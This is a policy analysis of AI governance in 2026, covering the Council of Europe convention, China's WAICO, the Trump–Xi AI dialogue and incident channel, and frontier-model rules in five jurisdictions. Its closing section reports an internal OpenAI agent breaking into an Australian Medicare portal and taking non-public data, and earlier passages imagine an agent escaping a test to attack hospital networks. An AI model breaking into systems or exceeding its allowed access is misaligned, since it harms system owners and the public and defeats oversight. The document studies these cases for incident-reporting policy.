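The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the three that would give governments detailed legal duties about how AI affects people. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The talks took about two years. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the convention a landmark but notes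 the trade-offs negotiators made to reach consensus.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (full text in Council of the EU, 2024) requires governments that join to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and require those responsible for AI systems to identify and reduce risks to those rights. They must also consider whether some uses call for a pause or a ban. The convention sets no compute threshold and has no special rules for frontier models.

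The convention also has large exemptions. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The research exemption resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, and its condition about testing might cover a model that escapes a test and breaks into someone else's computers.

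The convention's biggest compromise is probably its treatment of private companies. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*. Nearly all frontier developers are private companies, so two parties to the treaty can place quite different duties on the same developer.

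The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but looks very unlikely to ratify it under Donald Trump. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and appears to be the only signatory to have done so. Magliveras's statement in August 2026 that nobody had ratified it was therefore slightly out of date. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that countries are still signing, including Armenia in January 2026 and Albania in June.

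The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If four more parties ratified before the end of December 2026, it would come into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

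China took no part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other countries to join, but only if every existing party agrees, which probably rules China out.

### States that belong to more than one body

The three arrangements are less separate than a map of WAICO's signatories suggests. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 of them by region. Several also belong to groups that the United States or its allies lead:

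| Country | Signed the WAICO agreement | Other commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 31 July 2026 | Signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024 |
| Brazil | 16 July 2026 | Has adhered to the OECD's AI principles since 2019 |
| Kenya | 16 July 2026 | Belongs to the international network of testing institutes |
| Kazakhstan | 16 July 2026 | Joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative in June 2026 |
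| Serbia | 16 July 2026 | Is a member state of the Council of Europe |

Pax Silica is a group of countries that Washington brought together in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Kazakhstan joined around the group's June summit and also signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. At the WAICO launch in Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and predicted that the organization could become a leading institution.

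Georgia has signed both the convention and the WAICO treaty, and both may one day bind it. They don't conflict on paper, because the convention would require Georgia to protect people's rights when it uses AI, and nothing in WAICO's listed functions would prevent that. A conflict could arise if, for example, WAICO adopted a standard for public cameras that the convention's principles did not allow. Neither treaty is in force now. While Georgia decides whether to ratify them, its signatures oblige it only not to undermine them.

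The G20 also provides a weaker link. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are all members and backed its AI principles in 2019, so WAICO's largest members and the OECD countries already share some vocabulary. But no OECD member is among the 37 signatories on the list, so most countries outside China that have strict AI laws or leading developers will have no vote on what WAICO adopts.

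### Whether WAICO divides AI governance

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, thinks WAICO is part of a Chinese strategy to build parallel institutions. He argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO can be effective without replacing the UN or the OECD, by training officials, setting technical standards and building lasting networks. He thinks its members can then promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums, and he expects these approaches to favour state control of information over human rights.

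Some evidence supports Caster. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, found no reference to human rights in the launch statements beyond the "safe use of AI", although the agreement itself was not yet public when he wrote. China did something similar in finance when it founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after Western governments refused to give up their leading positions in the older institutions. However, the agreement commits WAICO to work towards convergence with the UN process, which would be odd for an organization meant to bypass it. Caster would reply that China prefers the UN forums where governments dominate, so working with the UN need not mean accepting civil society's role.

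Supporters see WAICO as a response to exclusion. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of developing countries. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Hárs notes that Guterres did not endorse WAICO.

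The complaint about exclusion is well founded, since the G7 and the OECD consist mainly of rich countries and Kenya is the only African member of the testing network. But WAICO isn't the only remedy. Some of the experts at the closed meeting in July described the UN Dialogue, held ten days before the signing in Shanghai, as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance. WAICO's main attraction is that it offers training and technology as well as discussion. Its appeal still has limits, since only 13 of Africa's more than 50 countries are among the 37 signatories.

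Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, suspects that both sides treat WAICO too much as a rule-making body. On present evidence, she sees it mostly as a way to group together aid and training that China already provides country by country. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through cheap open-weight models than through official documents. American policy may encourage this. After the June ban on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, a government that had built services on them would have reason to prefer a model it can download and keep.

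Blablová also warns that the spread of Chinese models through WAICO could increase the risk of misuse, because studies have found that some leading ones are easier to trick into breaking their rules than comparable Western models. The spread could instead reduce that risk if members that depend on these models used WAICO to demand better testing. Unlike the Council of Europe, WAICO includes the home government of many of the main open-weight developers.

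WAICO has no rules of its own yet, so the charge that it splits AI governance is premature. A split would probably start with technical standards. Suppose the Council adopted a chatbot testing method based on China's national standard, which covers 31 mostly content-related risks, while the testing network extended its own guide to AI agents. Kenya would belong to both bodies, so its regulator would have to decide whether one set of test results could satisfy them. The regulator would probably find the conflicts before anyone in Washington or Beijing did.

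WAICO's Council can grant observer status to any state or intergovernmental organization, which will let governments follow such work without joining. The United States is unlikely to ask for it, because the stated aims of its own testing centre include countering authoritarian influence. Singapore is a more plausible candidate. It has not signed the agreement but already works with both the testing network and Chinese researchers.

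## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 and the AI incident channel

The United States has stayed out of WAICO, and China has never belonged to the international network of testing institutes. The UN forum that includes both countries meets once a year and makes no decisions, so most agreements they might reach with each other on AI depend on direct talks.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open.

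### Beijing in May, New York in September

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, the first American president to do so in nine years. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments the month before, and he and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. Specialists in a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, saw uncertain promise in the new channels for consultation.

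China also had a reason to keep talking that had little to do with AI safety. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and avoid new American tariffs and export controls. Such measures are more awkward to impose when relations are friendly and several more summits are planned.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks for the United States and spent the summer describing AI as a race. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

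Less than two weeks later, on the weekend of 19–20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for the eighth round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that AI was on the agenda. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about such incidents. China's commerce ministry called the session the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held an official meeting on AI outside that mechanism, in Geneva in 2024.

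Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, but in 2026 both governments put their trade negotiators in charge of the AI talks. Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention, so this dialogue is less likely to lapse after one meeting. But neither man's staff tests AI models, and a breakdown over tariffs could now stop the AI talks as well.

### The two texts of September

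Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump wrote that super intelligence (SI), his new name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, cited by Stan (2026) in *'Always under human control'*, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse of the technology. In Geneva, the Americans had complained that China was misusing AI.

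The two governments issued separate statements rather than a joint one. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on Friday 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of China's eight points. The American wording below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both clauses.

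| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
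| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from these differences, the clauses match almost word for word, so officials must have negotiated them together. The most visible difference is the name. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China kept "AI" throughout its own text. Outside the Trump administration, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Read literally, "SI incidents" could exclude a case in which an ordinary AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The officials who run the channel will presumably not read it that way, but they need a definition that does not depend on the name.

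The difference between "by" and "in" is smaller. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. Under either wording, the governments could count the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen as the next exchange.

In both versions, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views. Neither text tasks it with writing rules, comparing tests or making decisions. China's announcement adds, outside the eight points, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The governments have not explained whether an accident with a military AI system would be handled through the military line, the AI channel or both.

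### Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Besides the alerts, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This goes further than the September texts. If American and Chinese testers described their methods to each other, the two regimes could start building a shared vocabulary, which is the second rung of the ladder.

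Trump and Xi met nine days later, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ considerably, and some are much more reliable than others.

In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua presents these as each president's own remarks and reports only one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The article does not mention AI guardrails, military AI or a separate AI session.

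The claim that attracted most attention came from Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He described the agreement at one point as covering "any military decisions that SI makes" and at others as covering only "major" actions or operations. A ship's defensive gun that picks its own targets because incoming missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to react would need a human in the loop under the broad version, but probably not under the narrow one.

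If the two governments did agree on this, it extends the statement Joe Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the Lima statement in their official summaries, but Beijing does not appear to have confirmed the 2026 military understanding. Xi's line about human control is too general to count as confirmation, since he had used similar words in September. For now, the claim rests on a description of a private conversation by the US Treasury secretary, who is not responsible for the armed forces.

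The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is even weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish them, without explaining what they were. It also reported that the two had agreed to maintain the tariff truce, which was still unsettled two days later according to the Reuters report. The phrase also fits badly with Trump's public statement at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most likely explanation is that "minimum guardrails" was a loose name for the military understanding.

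### Whether the November exchange took place

No report of a separate AI session in November had emerged by early December. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin, argued on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, that the dialogue should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. The accompanying caption still described the next session as due that month.

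Officials may have met quietly, perhaps in Shenzhen, where Bessent was travelling with Trump. They may also regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described this as a new Shenzhen dialogue on superintelligence. But the presidents could not have covered the outstanding work in a few minutes.

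After the Washington summit, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* set out what the November session might cover. It was published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account that belongs to China's state broadcaster and often carries what officials want known. The article cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that both countries planned to take up specifics in November. The agenda began with definitions of a major risk and of the model behaviours that amount to a serious loss of control. Next came rules for reporting incidents, including which ones to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report. The last item was wider participation, so that other countries could be heard.

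The agenda is sensible and close to what an American official might have written. If the governments settled any of it in November, they have not made the result public.

### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test on a Saturday night and begins breaking into hospital computers in Chengdu. Chinese defenders see an attack coming from American servers and can't tell whether a company has lost control of its software or the US government has ordered the attack. Within an hour, US officials could send a message that names the model, lists the addresses it is attacking from and explains how to block it. But first, someone in Washington has to learn of the escape, judge it serious enough to report, reach an available official in Beijing, and convince that official that the message is genuine.

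| Element | What the two governments have to settle | What they have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents require a warning, and how soon | No definition; Bessent refers to "serious" incidents |
| Staffed desk | Which office sends and receives messages at any hour | Nothing |
| Authentication | How each side knows that a message is real | Nothing |
| Duty to answer | How fast the other side must reply, and with what | Nothing |

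Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what the notifications would contain. Seven weeks later, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Some secrecy would be normal, especially about authentication, but there is less reason to hide a threshold, since companies have to know it to report incidents in time.

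The threshold for reporting is hard to set. If it is too low, both desks receive so many reports of minor faults that they stop reading them closely. If it requires deaths or great damage, as most of the definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53 does, the warning arrives after the harm. A better trigger might be loss of control combined with a way to spread across the border, for example an agent that its developer cannot stop and has reached the open internet. The developer could recognize that situation before anyone knew how much harm it would cause.

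A desk's usefulness also depends on the information it receives. No federal law requires American developers to report frontier incidents, so the US government might learn about an escape through a company's blog post, as the EU did in July. China has deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents, but it did not design them for a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory. The channel would work much better if each country first required its own developers to report incidents quickly.

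Which agency hosts the American desk also matters. The Treasury has led the talks, but CAISI, which has the staff who test models, is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce also writes the chip restrictions that China most resents. If the desk were at CAISI, a Chinese official calling about a runaway model would have to call the department that wrote those restrictions.

Authenticating officials is harder now that software can cheaply forge their voices, which once took a skilled impersonator. AI models that can break into well-defended networks might also break into the channel. The channel therefore probably needs its own equipment and encryption keys that officials exchange by hand.

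A duty to answer leaves open how much else a government must reveal. In the Chengdu example, the agent may be getting into hospitals through a software flaw that is not publicly known. Washington could help most by describing the flaw so that Chinese engineers can fix it. But American intelligence agencies may be using the same flaw against Chinese targets, or may fear that China would use it against American hospitals before they were protected. The two governments could agree in advance on a minimum message, such as the model's name, the time it escaped and the addresses it is using, and let the sender decide whether to share more.

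### The record of earlier hotlines

Journalists have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was in fact a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to transmit, translate and decode. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up a direct line, which was running by the end of August. They chose text because a written message is harder to misunderstand and gives the reader time to think. Operators tested the line every hour. Each country delivered coding tapes to the other through its embassy, so only someone with the matching tape could send a message that decoded properly.

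The Washington–Moscow hotline proved useful in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and American and Soviet leaders used it to explain their intentions, including their fleet movements in the Mediterranean. In the late 1980s the two countries added centres, staffed around the clock, to exchange notices about missiles and nuclear forces. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended that arrangement to cyber incidents, so that one side could ask about a suspicious attack before assuming the other was responsible. The cyber arrangement is probably the closest precedent for an AI channel. In 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the US presidential election, which shows that delivering a message reliably does not guarantee that the other government will heed it.

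The American experience with hotlines to China has been worse. The two countries agreed in the late 1990s to set up a line between their presidents. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, and for hours Chinese officials did not take American diplomats' calls. The two defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its hotlines to China, they had rung for hours in an empty room.

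Beijing has also withheld contact deliberately. It suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. It refused a Pentagon request for a call between the defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The presidents agreed at Woodside that November to restore military contacts.

This pattern has at least two causes. A Chinese duty officer has little authority to discuss a crisis until the leadership has settled its position, which it often has not done in the first hours. Chinese strategists also tend to see crisis lines as a favour to the United States, because the lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. On that view, leaving the phone unanswered helps discourage American patrols.

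The second reason applies much less to AI accidents. China gains nothing from learning late that an American AI agent is loose in its hospitals, and the United States would want to hear about a Chinese one. A warning line for accidents might therefore survive political quarrels better than a military hotline has. The first reason still applies in full, because an officer without permission to speak can't help in an AI emergency any more than in a naval one. The remedy is to give the desk standing authority to acknowledge messages and pass on technical facts, with no political content, and to test the line routinely so that calls become ordinary.

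The cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi reached in September 2015 shows how quickly a channel can fade without regular use. The two sides set up a hotline, promised to answer requests for help with cybercrime promptly, and agreed to hold ministerial meetings twice a year. Ministers met three times before Obama left office. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the meetings with a new dialogue, which held only one round. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The 2015 agreement supports this argument, because its provisions were better than anything published in 2026 and it still lapsed once the meetings stopped.

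### Chips, copying and guardrails

The dispute over chips has accompanied every American attempt to discuss AI with China. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell chips above set performance levels to China, because training and running the most capable models takes very large numbers of them. A Chinese company that cannot buy these chips may still be able to rent time on them in a data centre in another country, since the chips never enter China.

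On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department moved to restrict China's access further, including access through overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed". Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, and Bessent noted that they had ordered few as China tried to build its own supply. Xi still treated Trump warmly at the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. But analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new chip limits first among the threats to the détente, along with the unfinished tariff deal and Washington's changing politics.

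The timing may show that the AI dialogue is now strong enough to continue despite a dispute that ruined the Geneva talks. Or the dialogue may have survived because it has not yet required anything of either side. The second explanation seems better supported, though the first could still prove right if the governments now settle the details of the channel.

American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also accused Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than working out how to produce such answers independently. The accusation makes incident reports more sensitive, because a Chinese developer that explained in detail how its model had gone wrong might reveal how it had trained the model, and an American company that described a failure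 would be giving technical information to a suspected copier. But distillation is also a safety reason to share more, since the copy can pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards, and a flaw found in one may be present in the other in a worse form.

After Shenzhen, Bessent added a third grievance, that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against these models. To Chinese officials, this sounds much like the chip policy presented as a safety measure. Bessent insisted that the competition would not affect the military understanding, and he may be right, because that promise is narrow and both sides want to keep it anyway.

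Trump's position limits the dialogue more than any of these disputes. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An incident channel is one of the few measures he can accept, because it does not slow AI development. Any agreement to hold back a dangerous model would require him to change his mind, and the United States would also need a legal power over releases that Congress has not granted.

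### How much the channel is worth

The day after the Washington summit, analysts thought the new AI channel might matter more in the long run than the extended tariff truce (The News International, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*, 2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The argument is that a staffed and funded office tends to outlast the personal warmth between two presidents, which disappears when one of them leaves power.

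Supporters can also point out that the channel doesn't require either country to trust the other's tests, slow its own companies or admit inspectors. If it prevents even one accident from being mistaken for an attack, the benefit will far outweigh the effort of running it. Each real incident reported through it would also give both governments a shared case to study, which 玉渊谭天 considers necessary for understanding how the risks develop.

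Skeptics first point out that the channel does not yet have an office, a budget or a duty roster. *The Manila Times*, in a report that ChinaTechNews carried as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), found that the Washington visit had more pomp than substance. Kelly and colleagues, who favour the channel, also note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Given the record of unanswered calls, there is little reason to assume that Beijing would pick up. Officials in both capitals may also cite the channel as proof that they are managing the danger and put off harder measures at home.

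The skeptics are right about what exists today, but their case is weaker when they use the hotline record to predict how an AI channel would work. Most of the hotline failures came when one side wanted to punish the other, whereas an AI accident gives both sides a reason to answer. The governments could test this with little effort by naming the desk on each side and exchanging a practice message every week. If they can't do that within a few months of agreeing to the channel, the supporters' hopes for a lasting arrangement will look misplaced.

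The presidents' next chance to act is the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami in mid-December. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent told his New York audience that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year. The known topics for Miami are tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January. Neither government has publicly put the AI channel on the agenda, though the action plan they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up would be an obvious place for it.

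## One model and one incident under five sets of rules in late 2026

Governments can share over a warning line only what they know, and much of that has to come from developers. What they learn therefore depends on which models the rules cover and which incidents companies must report. The European Union, California, New York, China and South Korea all have rules on both. The easiest way to see how much these rules differ is to apply them to the same two models and then to a real incident.

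Japan adds no comparable duty because its AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on companies to cooperate with the government and sets no penalties. Britain adds none either, because it has no statute on frontier models. It relies on existing regulators and on developers voluntarily giving access to its AI Security Institute.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, five months after the EU's safety duties for frontier AI models began to apply and three weeks after California's. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the Act's own safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, a claim that is hard to defend given the earlier rules.

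The Act sets duties in three areas. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so and label what it produces. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, such as software that screens job or loan applicants, must manage its risks and have people supervise it. They must also give a "meaningful explanation" of its results, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The third area covers the most capable models. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to deal with the Act's duties before they enter the market.

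Article 32 covers the most capable models. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists three conditions that must all be met for it to apply: the model's training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the model uses cutting-edge technology, and it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's fundamental rights. The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

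A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or more than a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the company's safety results.

Enforcement is light for now. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and during that time it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. Even afterwards, the highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

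The details of Article 32 were also still unsettled in August, when the ministry was consulting on a draft notice. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to wait. A working group that the ministry set up in March was already reviewing the Act, and BSA expected the group to consider whether compute is still the right test. BSA's members would benefit from a delay, but BSA reasonably objects that companies might build procedures for rules that soon change.

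### Which laws cover the two models

In this example, one company with annual revenue above $500 million offers two models to the public in all five places. The larger model has 10¹² parameters and 5 × 10¹³ training tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The smaller model has 3 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens, which gives 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates of the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, are roughly the same as the smaller model's.

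The larger model is above every compute threshold. The EU presumes it carries systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies in full. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. South Korea's Article 32 applies if the model also meets the two other tests, which a leading model in wide use probably would.

The smaller model used 2.7 times as much compute as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold in the other three laws. The company would therefore have to do a full risk assessment under the EU's rules, even though the model is too small for the frontier rules in California, New York and South Korea. The company could ask the Commission for an exemption on the grounds that the model is well behind the frontier. In South Korea, it would still have to label the model's output, and it would have further duties if it sold the model for screening job applicants.

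China's filing rules have no compute threshold. Both models need a filing because they power a public service that could influence opinion. Neither would need one if it were used only internally.

Laws with the same threshold can also count compute differently. California's law counts the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning. South Korea's draft notice, as BSA describes it, counts all computation related to training, including data preparation. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and another 10²⁵ to clean and rewrite the training text with an older model. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, so the model would meet the threshold in South Korea but possibly not in California.

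The Korean draft can also produce a lower count because it lets developers exclude computation that did not materially improve the model's performance. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a material contribution. A developer close to the threshold would have an incentive to decide that some of its computation contributed little.

BSA raises another problem with the draft. A company that substantially changes someone else's model and pushes it over the threshold would take on all the duties of Article 32. It would have to assess risks from the original training without access to the original data, while the first developer, who has the data, might have none of these duties. Pushing the smaller model over the threshold would take another 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning, so the problem is likely to arise only with models that start near the threshold.

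Korea's requirement for cutting-edge technology may matter more over time. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be ordinary in a few years and no longer fall under Article 32, while California and New York would still cover it unless lawmakers raised their threshold. The Korean test adjusts as technology advances, but a company can't be sure in advance when its duties will end.

The laws also differ in where they apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California wrote its law to apply outside the state too. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

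### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or other personal information.

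OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and 29 days after recording it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach a week after that. The government made it public on 24 September, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

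The table compares the coverage of the two models with the rules for an incident of this kind. The incident rules come mainly from METR (2026), which compares the American state laws with the EU's code of practice, and from the text of New York's law in *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026). The Korean reporting rules come from the August draft.

| | EU | California | New York | China | South Korea |
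|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Covered | Covered | Covered from January 2027 | Covered if public | Covered if it meets two other tests |
| Smaller model (2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if public | Outside Article 32 |
| Tests other than compute | Commission can add or exempt models | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Same revenue test; link to New York | Public service that could influence opinion | Cutting-edge technology; widespread effects |
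| Reportable incident | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious cyber breach | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen parameters; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious cybersecurity incident; illegal content | Actual harm to life, bodily safety or fundamental rights; serious harm to public safety |
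| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | 4 hours for most network operators | 24 hours, with further reports 7 and 15 days later |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Internet regulator (CAC), usually its provincial office | Ministry of Science and ICT |
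| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 10 million yuan | 30 million won |
| Must the company tell the affected foreign government? | No | No | No | No | No |

If every deadline had applied and had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report to South Korea by 13 August, New York by 15 August, the EU by 17 August and California by 27 August. The email to Australia came about two weeks after the last of these dates. But most of the delay came before 12 August, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not shorten the eight weeks in which nobody noticed it.

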